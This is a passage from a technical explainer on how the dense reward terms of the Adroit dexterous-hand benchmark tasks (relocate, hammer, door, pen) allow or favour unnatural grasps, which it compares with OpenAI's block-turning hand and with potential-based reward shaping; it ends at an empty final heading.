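# Unnatural hand motion under shaped rewards in dexterous manipulation, and its correction with human demonstrations

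## What do the Adroit hand tasks ask for, and what do their rewards pay for?

Dexterous manipulation is the handling of objects with a many-fingered hand, such as gripping a tool, turning a pen between the fingertips, or working a latch. It is hard for robots because the hand has a couple of dozen joints to coordinate and its contacts with the object keep changing. One approach is to let a simulated hand learn by trial and error, guided by a numerical score for progress that a programmer supplies. Hands that learn this way often complete the task, but with odd grasps and erratic movements. The score might not constrain how the hand moves, or it might reward the wrong way of moving, and telling which requires knowing what the score contains.

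### Policies, returns and rewards

The trial-and-error method is reinforcement learning. At each time step a program receives a description of the situation (the state), issues a command (the action) and gets back a number, the reward. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, usually a neural network. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the average return, which for a policy π is

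η(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over many episodes. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.995, for example, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 61 percent of its value.

The return depends only on the rewards and when they arrive, so two ways of moving that produce the same rewards at the same times have the same return, however different they look to a person watching.

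A sparse reward, the simplest kind, depends only on whether the task is done. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) treats this as the ideal case. A dense or "shaped" reward instead gives credit at every step for signs of progress, such as a shrinking distance between the hand and an object. Its designer builds in some of their own idea of the solution.

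### The Adroit hand and its four tasks

Rajeswaran and colleagues built four tasks around a simulated version of Adroit, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom, or independent ways its joints can move. The first, middle and ring fingers have four each, the little finger and thumb have five each, and the wrist has two. The hand uses position control, so each action is a list of desired joint angles, and an actuator at each joint drives it towards its angle. MuJoCo, a physics simulator with stable contact dynamics, computes the contact between the fingers and objects. It can also simulate touch, but the researchers left that out for simplicity, so their policies work mainly from joint angles and the positions of objects.

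The Farama Foundation maintains the current versions of the tasks in Gymnasium-Robotics, a library of simulated robots. The tasks are still used as a benchmark. For example, *OGPO* (2026) presents a method for fine-tuning robot policies and tests it on all four. The hand is attached to an arm, and how freely the arm can move differs from task to task.

| Task | What has to happen | How the arm can move | Controls, hand included |
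|---|---|---|---|
| Relocate | Pick up a ball and carry it to a target in the air | Three translations, three rotations | 30 |
| Hammer | Pick up a hammer and drive a nail into a board | Two rotations | 26 |
| Door | Undo a latch and swing the door open | One translation (towards the door), three rotations | 28 |
| Pen | Turn a pen in the hand to match a target orientation | Not at all | 24 |

The documentation's introductory text gives the hammer and pen systems 28 degrees of freedom, but its lists of controls have 26 entries for the hammer and 24 for the pen. *Going with the Flow* (2026), a paper on learned models for dexterous robots, reports the same four totals as the table.

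Each attempt starts from a slightly different set-up. The simulator places the ball at random on the table and the target at a height of 15 to 35 centimetres. It also shifts the door, changes the height of the nail and picks a new orientation for the pen. Friction makes two of the tasks harder. The nail can absorb up to 15 newtons of force before it moves, so the hand has to strike it with some strength. The latch has both dry friction and a torque that holds the door shut.

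What counts as success? Rajeswaran and colleagues state it mostly in words: the ball comes within a small distance of the target, the pen matches its target orientation within a tolerance, the door touches its stopper, and the whole length of the nail is inside the board. *On the Utility of Koopman Operator Theory in Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills* (2023) puts numbers to these conditions, with settings from earlier work:

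- At the last step, the nail is within 0.01 (one centimetre) of its goal position.
- At the last step, the door is open by more than 1.35 radians, about 77 degrees.
- The ball is within 10 centimetres of the target for more than 10 steps.
- The pen's orientation similarity exceeds 0.90 for more than 10 steps. This similarity is the dot product of the actual and the desired direction, and 0.90 corresponds to an error of about 26 degrees.

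Other papers use different success thresholds. *Physics-Based Dexterous Manipulations with Estimated Hand Poses and Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts the door as open at 1.0 radian but requires the ball to be within 5 centimetres of the target and the pen's similarity to be above 0.95. Success rates from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable. All the conditions concern the object, so a ball at the target counts as a success whichever fingers brought it there.

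### Why a reward for success alone did not work

When a task has a success condition, the obvious reward is a sparse one. The Farama Foundation's *Adroit Hand* page lists a sparse variant of each task, which gives a reward of 10 for achieving the goal and −0.1 otherwise. A policy can't learn anything from this reward until it succeeds by accident.

The main algorithm of Rajeswaran and colleagues, the natural policy gradient, shows why. The policy gives a probability distribution over actions, and the program draws each action from it, so that the hand tries slightly different movements every time. After a batch of episodes the algorithm computes the average, over all the steps, of

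∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a)

The first factor is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make action a more probable in state s. The second is the advantage, an estimate of how much better things went after that action than they usually go from that state. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The "natural" version also rescales the step, which does not matter here. If no episode in the batch succeeds, they all bring the same rewards, so no action looks better than any other and the update has no basis for changing the policy.

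Rajeswaran and colleagues found that policies exploring at random under the sparse reward never succeeded on relocate, hammer or door, three of the four tasks, and so never learned. To earn its first reward on relocate, a hand would have to reach the ball, close on it, lift it and carry it to the target, all through random variation in 30 controls. *REvolveR* (2022), a paper on transferring policies from one robot to another, later reported that none of its comparison methods ever received a positive reward on the same three tasks when the reward was sparse.

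The exception was the pen task, where the natural policy gradient reached a 90 percent success rate with the sparse reward but needed 2,900 rounds of training. Each round had 200 two-second attempts, for a total of about 322 hours of robot time. Training probably succeeded because the pen starts in the palm. The hand doesn't have to discover how to reach or grasp, and some random finger movements will tip the pen the right way.

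With dense rewards the same algorithm learned all four tasks:

| Task | Robot hours to 90% success, sparse reward | Robot hours to 90% success, dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| Relocate | Never | 98 |
| Hammer | Never | 50 |
| Door | Never | 16.2 |
| Pen | 322 | 96 |

Some algorithms failed even with shaped rewards. Rajeswaran and colleagues also tried DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a method then common in robotics, and it did not learn successful policies despite the dense rewards and considerable tuning. The 2020 paper on estimated hand poses used a third algorithm, proximal policy optimization, and its policy trained on the task reward alone had a success rate of zero on relocate. The dense reward made these tasks learnable but not easy, and Rajeswaran and colleagues describe writing it as careful and laborious work.

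### The terms of the dense rewards

The coefficients below come from the Farama Foundation's pages *Adroit Relocate*, *Adroit Hammer*, *Adroit Door* and *Adroit Pen*. Reward amounts are per time step, and distances are in metres unless the table gives another unit.

| | Relocate | Hammer | Door | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm to object | −0.1 × distance to ball | −0.1 × distance to hammer | −0.1 × distance to handle | None |
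| Lifting or dropping | +1 if the ball is above 4 cm | +2 if the hammer is lifted more than 4 cm | None | −5 if the pen drops |
| Progress | While the ball is up: −0.5 × palm-to-target distance and −0.5 × ball-to-target distance | −1 × distance from hammer head to nail head; −10 × distance from nail head to board | −0.1 × squared error of the hinge angle | −0.1 × distance to target; + orientation similarity |
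| Bonuses | 10 within 10 cm of the target; 20 within 5 cm | 25 if the nail head is within 2 cm of the board; 75 within 1 cm | 2 past 0.2 radians; 8 past 1.0; 10 past 1.35 | If within 7.5 cm of the target: 10 for similarity above 0.90; 50 above 0.95 |
| Joint speed | None | −0.01 × norm of joint velocities | −0.00001 × norm of joint velocities | None |

The relocate reward has several stages. While the ball lies on the table away from the target, only the first term varies, and it penalises the palm's distance from the ball. This penalty is weak, at only 0.03 per step when the palm is 30 centimetres away. Once the ball rises above 4 centimetres, the reward increases by 1 per step, and two more penalties apply, which shrink as the palm and the ball approach the target. The final bonuses are much larger than any of these terms.

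The hammer reward has more parts because the task has more parts. Its first term again rewards bringing the palm to the object, and lifting the hammer adds 2. The term for the gap between the hammer head and the nail head weighs ten times as much per metre as the approach term, and the term for the nail itself weighs a hundred times as much as the approach term. The reward also includes a penalty on speed, which the documentation describes as minor and as a way to bound the velocity of the bodies in the simulation. The penalty covers 33 joint velocities, of which 26 belong to the hand and seven to the nail and the freely moving hammer, so a fast swing lowers the reward slightly through the hammer's own motion as well as the hand's.

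The door reward has the same structure as the hammer reward, but its speed penalty coefficient is a thousandth as large. The pen reward has no approach term or speed penalty.

By default, an episode lasts 200 steps. In relocate, hammer and door, it runs to the end even after the hand has succeeded, so the hand keeps receiving bonuses while the object stays where it should be. A pen episode ends as soon as the pen is within 7.5 centimetres of the target with a similarity above 0.95.

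The documentation is unclear about whether a larger bonus replaces the smaller one or is added to it, which matters for any calculation. *REvolve* (2024), a paper on writing rewards with language models, prints the three door bonuses under a single brace. That notation normally selects one value, but the three conditions overlap, so this is inconclusive. *Physics-Based Dexterous Manipulations with Estimated Hand Poses and Residual Reinforcement Learning* provides better evidence because its experiments kept the task rewards of the original environments. Its appendix writes the bonuses for relocate, hammer and door as sums, with one term for each threshold passed. On that reading, the bonuses total 30 per step when the ball is within 5 centimetres of the target, 100 when the nail is fully driven and 20 when the door is fully open.

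The same appendix helps show whether today's tasks reward the same things as the originals. The original code is in the mj_envs repository, which is linked from the project page for DAPG, the training method that Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced with the tasks. The current version is refactored from a copy in D4RL, a collection of reinforcement learning datasets. The 2020 appendix and the current documentation list the same bonus sizes but differ on two thresholds. In the appendix, the hammer's bonus of 75 applies within 10 centimetres instead of 1, and the door's bonus of 2 applies past 1.2 radians instead of 0.2. Both look like misprints. As printed, the hammer reward would give three times as much for a roughly placed nail as it adds for a well-driven one, and *REvolve* also lists 0.2 for the door. The appendix omits the approach terms and speed penalties, so today's tasks probably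 match the originals on those too, but the evidence is weaker.

### What no term measures

In relocate, the reward depends only on the positions of the centre of the palm, the ball and the target. In hammer and door, the hand measurements used in the reward are the position of the centre of the palm and how fast the joints turn. In pen, every term concerns the pen's position or orientation, and none concerns the hand.

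None of the four rewards has a term for which finger touches what, the type of grasp, the posture of the wrist, or the direction the palm faces. A bent wrist changes the reward only if it moves the centre of the palm or the object. The speed penalties don't account for posture either, because they depend on how fast a joint turns, not on the position it ends up in.

In relocate, the policy receives a state of 39 numbers, 30 of which are the positions of the arm, wrist and finger joints. The simulator has the hand's whole posture at every step, so the reward function could use it, but the only part of the posture it uses is the location of the palm.

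Physics still rules out many ways of moving the hand. A hand that holds the hammer too loosely will not drive in a nail that resists with 15 newtons, and a hand that never turns the latch will not open the door. Within those limits, the designers had no simple formula for a proper grip. Rajeswaran and colleagues remark that people have quite robust mental models of how to do such tasks, but that these are hard to express as a mathematical reward.

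## How do hands trained on these rewards move?

Rajeswaran and colleagues used their dense rewards to train hands from scratch, without human demonstrations, and scored each policy by how many of 100 attempts succeeded. The natural policy gradient scored high and DDPG failed, so the experiment's evidence about successful hands comes from a single algorithm.

### What the Adroit hands did

The researchers also wanted to know whether the movements were safe for a physical robot and whether they looked nimble and human-like. They concluded that the hands often moved unnaturally, and they published four pictures to show what they meant:

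- During pick-up, the hand holds a finger in a position that they call unnatural and "socially unacceptable", apparently because it resembles a rude gesture.
- In two pictures, the hand has an unnatural grasp on the hammer.
- In the last, the hand uses its wrist in an unnatural way to unlatch the door.

Because success depends only on the object, the same policies could combine high scores with odd grasps.

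Rajeswaran and colleagues also describe the movements as noisy and erratic. The still pictures show only postures, so the evidence for this description is their video. None of the pictures shows the pen task.

This evidence is limited. The researchers write that the quality of a movement is hard to quantify, and they offer no measure of it, such as distance from recorded human movements, ratings by outside viewers, or a count of attempts that looked odd. They were just as informal in judging that hands trained with human demonstrations moved more naturally. They also worked entirely in simulation, so they could not test whether a real hand would withstand the movements. But a bad grip on a hammer is easy to recognise, and the pictures are enough to show that a policy can succeed while handling objects strangely, though not how often this happens.

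### Later reports of the same fault

Rajeswaran and colleagues note that unnatural behaviour was already common in deep reinforcement learning, citing work on simulated walking and running. Later papers on robot hands also mention unnatural motion, mostly to justify a new method and without measuring it. In *Dexterous Functional Grasping*, Agarwal, Uppal and colleagues (2023) write that a hand with many joints easily gets into physically inconsistent poses or collides with itself, so they restrict their robot to poses derived from human hands. According to *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), the designers of Bi-DexHands, a platform of simulated two-handed tasks, did not consider human-likeness when they wrote its rewards.

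A similar problem may arise without a learned policy. In *DexSim2Real²* (2024), a planner chooses the hand's movements by testing candidates in simulation. When the researchers removed terms from its reward one at a time, the full reward beat every reduced version except the one without a contact term, which finished one task in fewer steps. They suggest that without this term the planner might try unconventional hand postures. If so, the odd postures didn't hurt its performance, and the policy gradient can't be their only cause.

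Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the broadest version of the complaint in *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking*, which presents AdaDex, a method that trains a hand partly on a recorded human movement. They argue that policies trained only to bring an object to a goal converge on "unnatural, unreliable finger strategies", because the reward specifies where the object should end up but not how to get it there. They say such a policy could grab a hammer by its head or pinch it halfway along the shaft. They name SimToolReal and Dex4D, two systems from earlier in 2026, as examples.

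In *SimToolReal*, Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to move simulated tools with a five-fingered hand on an arm, through a series of goal poses (positions and orientations). In *Dex4D*, Kuang, Park and colleagues (2026) did much the same with a four-fingered hand and 3,200 objects. Both rewards are dense, although the AdaDex paper describes them as sparse, and they resemble the reward for the Adroit relocate task. They give credit for bringing the fingers close to the object and moving the object towards its goal, with a bonus for arrival. SimToolReal also has a small penalty on joint speed. Dex4D has penalties on large actions and on curled fingers, which its designers included to discourage exaggerated motions.

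How good is the evidence that these hands move unnaturally? In the AdaDex paper, Kuang and colleagues tested SimToolReal but not Dex4D. They fine-tuned the SimToolReal policy separately for each of 12 objects, including an apple, a bowl and a wineglass, and compared it with AdaDex on recorded human movements. They show pictures of grasps that they consider unnatural, and they report how far the robot's wrist was from the person's:

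| Measure, on the movements used to train AdaDex | SimToolReal | AdaDex |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the recorded wrist position | 21.4 cm | 2.8 cm |
| Average error in wrist orientation | 65° | 11° |
| Share of the movement completed before the object strayed too far | 10% | 97% |

The wrist figures are weak evidence of how natural the motion is. AdaDex had trained on these recordings and received wrist goals, while SimToolReal received only object goals and used a different hand, mounted on an arm. A large error therefore shows that SimToolReal did not match one person's motion in one recording, which it was not trained to do. The AdaDex paper acknowledges that most of the objects were also unlike the long, handled tools in SimToolReal's original training.

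The evidence that SimToolReal is unreliable is mixed. It was much worse than AdaDex at following the recorded object movements. But when given ten random goals in a row, it reached all ten in 32 percent of attempts, compared with 27 percent for AdaDex. AdaDex still reached more goals on average.

Kedia and colleagues scored the 120 real-robot trials in the SimToolReal paper only by the pose of the tool, so the results don't show whether the hand's grips and movements would look normal to a person. They do report skills that, according to the AdaDex paper, this kind of training rarely discovers. For example, the hand picked up a light claw hammer lying flat, turned it 90 degrees within its grasp and swung it, reaching 95 percent or more of the goal poses on average. Failed grasps caused only 3.6 percent of all failures, and the most common cause was the cameras losing track of the tool. These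 results weaken the claim that goal-reaching policies can't learn to regrasp a tool.

In the Dex4D paper, Kuang and colleagues succeeded in 45 of 80 real trials. They report that the hand learned to rotate objects in its grasp and to flick a dropped object along the table with a finger, but that it sometimes knocked an object over by pushing against it to get a firm grip. They list the lack of any knowledge of human grasps as a limitation, which they attribute to a shortage of clean recordings and to the large difference between the robot's four thick fingers and a human hand. They expect human data and a slimmer hand to bring more functional behaviour and finer fingertip control.

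All four people who wrote Dex4D also co-wrote AdaDex, so their verdict on Dex4D is about their own earlier work. They had presumably watched that hand more than anyone else, but they were also arguing for its replacement, and they published no test of how naturally it moved.

### A hand that learned human grasps without demonstrations

The main counterexample comes from OpenAI. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained policies in simulation for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial five-fingered hand with 24 degrees of freedom, and then ran them on the real hand. The hand has to turn a block lying on its palm to a target orientation. When the block is within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the hand gets a new target. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, takes too long or completes 50 rotations.

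The reward at each step is

r_t = d_t − d_{t+1}

where d_t is the angle between the block's orientation and the target before the step, and d_{t+1} is the angle after it. The hand also receives 5 for reaching a target and −20 for dropping the block. Without discounting, the step rewards for one target add up to the total reduction in the angle, whichever fingers turned the block. Nothing in the reward describes the hand, and the researchers used no demonstrations.

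They nevertheless found many human grasps, both in simulation and on the robot. Using a published classification, they identified six types:

- tip pinch
- palmar pinch
- tripod grasp
- quadpod grasp
- five-finger precision grasp
- power grasp

The hand also repositioned its fingers in turn while the others held the block, used gravity to help move it, and pivoted it between two fingers. It pivoted the block mostly with the last segment of the finger, as adults do, whereas young children tend to use the segments nearer the palm.

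For precision grasps, however, the hand tended to use its little finger, where a person would normally use the index or middle finger. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest this is because the robot's little finger has an extra degree of freedom, which makes it more dexterous. They interpret this as the policy rediscovering human grasps and adapting them to the robot's hand.

The real hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist downwards, and the joint that tilts it also broke most often, so the researchers trained another policy with that joint locked. The median number of consecutive rotations on the real hand rose from 13 to 28.5. The hand also seemed to them to handle the block "much more deliberately", and many of the human grasps appeared frequently.

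### Why the two results differ

The two experiments have a lot in common: a five-fingered hand with 24 degrees of freedom, the MuJoCo simulator, and rewards that ignore grasp and posture. They differ in several other ways:

| | Adroit hands trained from scratch | OpenAI's hand |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Ball and hammer out of the hand, door latched, pen in the palm | Block on the palm |
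| Physics during training | The same in every attempt | Varied between attempts |
| Commands to the joints | Target angles | Changes of angle in 11 possible sizes, smoothed over time |
| Simulated experience | 16 to 98 hours | About 100 years |
| Evidence about naturalness | Four pictures and a video | Pictures of six grasps and a video |

The difference in tasks is probably an important part of the explanation. The OpenAI hand never had to reach for an object, pick it up from a table or use it as a tool, which is when the Adroit hands looked odd. The closest Adroit task is the pen, where the object also starts in the palm of a hand fixed in place, and Rajeswaran and colleagues published no picture of an unnatural pen movement. So the two papers don't clearly disagree about similar tasks.

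The style of movement also seems to depend on which joints the hand can use. A hand that can tilt its wrist can move the block with little finger work. When the researchers locked the wrist, the fingers had to do more, and the movement looked more careful. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of locking the wrist, because the researchers had trouble training the locked hand from scratch and instead continued training a policy that had learned with a free wrist.

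Varying the physics during training could also make the hand's grips look more human. Andrychowicz and colleagues changed the masses by up to 50 percent and the friction by up to 30 percent between attempts, added delays and noise to the commands, and applied small random forces to the block. A grip that works only at one level of friction would often fail under these conditions, so training should favour secure grips, which may tend to look more human.

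But their experiments did not test this. When they trained without any of the variation, the median number of rotations on the real hand fell from 13 to 0, which shows that the variation helped the policy transfer from the simulator to the robot. They did not report whether the policies trained without it used different grasps. SimToolReal and Dex4D also trained their policies with varied physics and random disturbances to the object, so if the AdaDex paper is right about how those policies move, such variation does not guarantee natural movement.

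The effect of more training also can't be separated from the effect of the variation. The OpenAI policy needed about three years of simulated experience to learn the task with fixed physics and about 100 years with varied physics. Even three years is more than 250 times what the Adroit hand needed for the pen task with a dense reward. The Adroit hands might have lost some of their odd motions with more practice, although a reward that doesn't depend on those motions gives no particular reason to expect it.

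Finally, Rajeswaran and colleagues picked out moments when the hand did something a person would not do, while Andrychowicz and colleagues looked for grasps that people also use. The same policy could produce examples of both. Human grasps are also easier to find with a block, because almost any secure hold between the thumb and one or more fingers is some kind of pinch, tripod or quadpod. A hammer has a conventional grip, so a wrong one stands out. Andrychowicz and colleagues saw the use of the little finger as a sensible adaptation to the robot's body, but someone collecting unnatural finger positions could have included the same grasp as an example.

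## Does the reward leave the movement open, or pay for the wrong one?

A policy can learn an unnatural grasp for two reasons. The grasp may get the same return as a normal one, so that chance decides which the policy learns. A little information about how to move is then enough to favor the normal grasp. Or the unnatural grasp may get a higher return, in which case a better training algorithm would only produce it more reliably, and the information about how to move has to outweigh the extra reward.

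### Two faults and a test

Suppose someone sorts all possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, where an acceptable policy completes the task and moves in a way that this person is content with. Let A be the set of acceptable policies, and let Π*(R) be the set of policies with the highest possible return under a reward R. There are three cases:

- Every policy in Π*(R) is in A. The reward is adequate.
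- Π*(R) contains some policies from A and some from outside it. The reward is underspecified.
- Π*(R) contains no policy from A, because some unacceptable policy has a higher return than every acceptable one. The reward is misspecified.

Nobody can list Π*(R) for a hand with 24 degrees of freedom, but we can use the definitions to test a reward by comparing the returns of a natural movement and an odd one. Equal returns point to underspecification, and a higher return for the odd movement points to misspecification.

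The two movements should succeed equally often and take equally long, or the comparison will mostly measure reliability and speed. The natural movement should also be well executed, since a clumsy example could score lower for reasons unrelated to its style. Because the Adroit rewards contain continuous distances, two movements will rarely score exactly the same, so a difference too small for the training algorithm to detect can be treated as a tie.

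### Two grips on the same ball

While the ball is in the air, the relocate reward at each step is

r = 1 − 0.1·d(palm, ball) − 0.5·d(palm, target) − 0.5·d(ball, target) + bonuses

where d is a distance in metres. Recorded returns discussed below indicate that the bonuses add up, to 30 per step when the ball is within 5 centimetres of the target.

Suppose two hands lift the ball at the same moment and carry it along the same path, with their palm centres in the same position at every step. One wraps all its fingers round the ball, while the other holds it with the thumb and two fingers and sticks the rest out. Every quantity in the formula is the same for both hands throughout, so their returns are identical. The odd finger position that Rajeswaran and colleagues photographed during pick-up could be an example of this.

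Suppose that the second hand holds the ball in its fingertips, 5 centimetres further from the palm. The first penalty grows by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 per step. With the ball at the target, the palm is also 5 centimetres further from the target, which adds another 0.025 in penalties. The total is 0.03 per step, or at most 6 points in an episode of 200 steps. The bonuses for a single step at the target are five times as large. A fingertip grip on a ball is normal for a person, so this small penalty happens to count against a natural grasp.

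When two grips earn the same reward, which one the hand learns probably depends on the history of training. Once one grip starts to succeed, the hand tries more movements close to it and may never sample an equally good grip with quite different joint angles. If a finger touches nothing, training doesn't push it consistently in any direction, so it can stay wherever the initial policy and random noise left it.

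### Haste and dropped balls

The reward depends far more on how soon the ball reaches the target than on how the hand grips it. Getting the ball there ten steps sooner earns the full bonuses for ten more steps, worth 300 points. The gain would still be 200 if the larger bonus replaced the smaller one instead of adding to it. The relocate reward has no penalty for speed, so a violent snatch loses reward only if it makes the hand drop the ball.

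The extra reward for arriving sooner can outweigh a 6 percent risk of dropping the ball. Suppose a careful policy always succeeds and brings the ball to the target at step 60. It then earns about 31 points per step for the remaining 140 steps, or 4,340 in all. A hastier policy arrives at step 50 and earns 4,650 when it succeeds. If it drops the ball in 6 percent of attempts and earns nothing in those, it still averages 4,371, slightly more than the careful policy.

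| Change in the movement | Approximate effect on the relocate return |
|---|---|
| Different fingers, same paths for palm and ball | 0 |
| Ball held 5 cm further from the palm | −6 at most |
| One more dropped ball per 100 attempts | −43 |
| Arrival one step sooner | +30 |
| Arrival ten steps sooner | +300 |

The hasty policy has a higher return even though the careful one succeeds more often. The reward is therefore misspecified for anyone who cares more about reliability than about a few steps' delay.

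The incentive to arrive sooner exists even without dense shaping. The Farama Foundation's sparse variant also rewards every successful step, so arriving ten steps sooner raises the return in the same proportion. A single reward on arrival would weaken the incentive but not remove it. With a discount factor of 0.995, a ten-step delay would reduce the value of that reward by about 5 percent.

Pressure to finish quickly explains the odd postures only if they save time. Bending the wrist to open a latch might be quicker than turning the whole forearm, in which case the reward would favour it. Rajeswaran and colleagues give no timings for the movements they pictured, so their evidence doesn't show whether the odd postures earned more reward than natural ones or the same amount.

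### A speed penalty that rarely matters

The hammer reward includes a penalty for joint motion, equal to 0.01 times the norm of the joint velocities at each step. Suppose all 26 joints of the hand and arm turn at 5 radians per second, fast enough to close a finger joint through its whole range in about a third of a second. The norm is then 5 × √26, or about 25.5, so the penalty is 0.255 per step, or 51 points over 200 steps. The hand receives at least 75 points for each step that the nail is fully in, so a hand moving this fast would score higher than one with no velocity penalty if it finished just one step sooner.

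Once the nail is in, a calm hand and a restless one receive the same bonuses, but the penalty still gives the calm hand a slightly higher return. The reward therefore favours the right movement here, and a policy that maximised the return would settle down after the last blow. It is unclear whether training can detect a difference of a quarter of a point when each step brings about 100. In the door task, where the coefficient is a thousandth as large, the same motion would lower the return by about 0.05 points over the whole episode, while a single step with the door fully open brings 20.

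The speed penalty also does not depend on where the hand holds the hammer, but the approach penalty might favour the wrong grip. The Farama Foundation describes it as 0.1 times the distance between the body frames of the palm and the hammer, and elsewhere lists the hammer's position as that of its centre of mass. If the hammer's body frame is at its centre of mass, a hand that grips the end of the handle, as a person would, is penalised more than one that grips close to the head. With the palm 15 centimetres further away, the penalty grows by 0.015 per step, or 3 points per episode. A poor grip that slows down the hammering would lose far more reward, so this term is unlikely to explain the odd hammer grasps.

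### What recorded returns can and cannot show

The same test should work on real recordings, and public datasets come close to supplying them. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) includes 25 human demonstrations and a set of "expert" recordings for each Adroit task. The expert recordings come from a policy that the DAPG researchers trained to copy human demonstrations and then tuned by reinforcement learning.

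*D4RL* uses a normalised scale:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

On this scale, *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) gives the human relocate data an average of 87 and the expert data 102. The gap is much larger on hammer (24 against 97) and door (28 against 101). Fu and colleagues print the results of their own experiments both as scores and as raw returns, which makes it possible to convert these averages back into points:

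| Task and data | Steps per episode | Average return | Steps at the goal that would earn as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocate, human | 398 | 3,690 | 119 |
| Relocate, expert | 200 | 4,330 | 140 |
| Hammer, human | 452 | 2,840 | 28 |
| Hammer, expert | 200 | 12,400 | 122 |
| Door, human | 269 | 780 | 39 |
| Door, expert | 200 | 2,920 | 146 |

The last column divides the return by the reward for one step at the goal (31, 102 and 20 points) and ignores the small penalties. The episode lengths for relocate come from Minari, a public library of recorded episodes. For relocate, de Lazcano's *Human* page lists 9,942 steps in 25 episodes, and the *Expert* page lists a million steps in 5,000 episodes. De Lazcano's *Human* page for door lists 6,729 steps and confirms that the environment uses the dense reward. The episode lengths for the hammer and door experts assume the default of 200 steps.

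These returns show that the bonuses are added together. If the larger bonus replaced the smaller one, an episode with the door fully open from the first step could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points, but the expert averages 2,920. For relocate, the maximum would be 4,200, below the expert's 4,330. For hammer, it would be 15,400, but a policy that Fu and colleagues trained to copy the expert reached 16,141.

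The reward also strongly favours speed. The relocate expert's return is about what it would earn if the ball reached the target around step 60 and stayed there until step 200. By the same estimate, the ball in an average human demonstration arrives around step 280. Rajeswaran and colleagues kept only successful demonstrations, but on this estimate a typical one would have earned almost nothing if cut off at the default 200 steps. The estimate is rough, because the person may have held the ball just outside the 5-centimetre zone before reaching the target, and the recordings may stop at different points after success.

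These figures do not show that the reward ranks odd movements above natural ones. The expert was first trained to copy the human demonstrations, so it is a poor example of odd movement. It is also much faster than the demonstrations, and the hammer and door figures depend on how long each recording continues after the task is done. No one has labelled either set of recordings for naturalness.

The pen data can't help. Its "human" demonstrations average 203, about twice the expert's 107, but they probably didn't come from people. Rajeswaran and colleagues found it hard to collect pen demonstrations in virtual reality, where the person can't feel the pen, so they used a policy trained by reinforcement learning instead.

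*D4RL* contains no successful policy trained from scratch on relocate, hammer or door. The one algorithm that Fu and colleagues trained without demonstrations, soft actor-critic, scored about 0 on all three tasks. A proper test would compare recordings of the policies with odd hand motion that Rajeswaran and colleagues trained with human recordings matched for arrival time and success.

The spread of the expert returns does help show whether the algorithm could detect a near-tie. On relocate, the standard deviation is about 20 normalised points, or 840 raw points per episode. The average of a batch of 200 episodes, the size that Rajeswaran and colleagues used, would vary by about 59 raw points through chance alone. The fingertip grip loses at most 6 points, about a tenth of that. The algorithm's advantage estimates remove some of the noise, so it might detect a somewhat smaller difference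 than this suggests, but the reward is still a very weak signal for choosing between the grips.

### Why safe shaping can't fix the grip

If dense rewards can change which behaviour is best, one might look for a kind of shaping that can't. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found it, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state, and adds to the reward for each step from state s to state s′ the amount

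F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long episode, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The potential of every state after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policies remain the best. In an episode that stops after a fixed number of steps, a term for the final state is also left over unless its potential is zero. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any shaping function of another form, there is an environment and a task reward for which the shaping makes every originally optimal policy suboptimal.

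Under potential-based shaping with a discount factor close to 1, a hand that returns to its starting state should end up with almost no net gain. If it lifts the ball and puts it back, it loses on the way down what it gained on the way up. The relocate reward fails this test because it adds 1 for every step that the ball is in the air and never subtracts it afterwards. A hand that holds the ball 30 centimetres from the target earns about 0.7 per step after the distance penalties, or up to 140 points per episode, while achieving nothing under the sparse reward. The approach penalties also fail because they depend on the hand's distance at each step, whereas potential-based shaping would reward only the change in distance.

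So the theorem offers no guarantee for the Adroit rewards. The shaping terms still probably don't change which policies are best on relocate, because a hand earns more from five steps with the ball at the target than from holding it in the air for a whole episode.

Even a reward that satisfied the theorem would not fix the odd grasps. Suppose the designer gave a high potential to states in which the hand has a human-like grip. The hand would gain reward when it took up the grip and lose the same amount when it let go, apart from discounting. A natural and an odd policy that had equal returns before this change would still have equal returns after it. OpenAI's block-turning reward is nearly potential-based, since its main term is exactly so if there is no discounting. That term ignores the fingers, so the human-like grasps that Andrychowicz and colleagues saw must have come from something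 else.

Potential-based shaping can still influence which of several equally good policies training finds first, since an early reward for a human-like grip steers exploration towards it. But *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) reports that methods guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged often perform worse than training on the dense reward alone. The tests covered 29 simulated robot tasks, 20 of them from a benchmark of two-handed manipulation.

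Their own method drops the guarantee. It trains one policy π_H on the dense reward only and a second policy π to solve

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

where J is the return under the task reward and H the return under the dense reward. Whenever π does worse at the task than π_H, the algorithm gives the task reward more weight. Such a constraint could let a designer add a term for posture to H with less risk to the success rate. But someone would still have to write that term.

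### Could anyone write the missing term?

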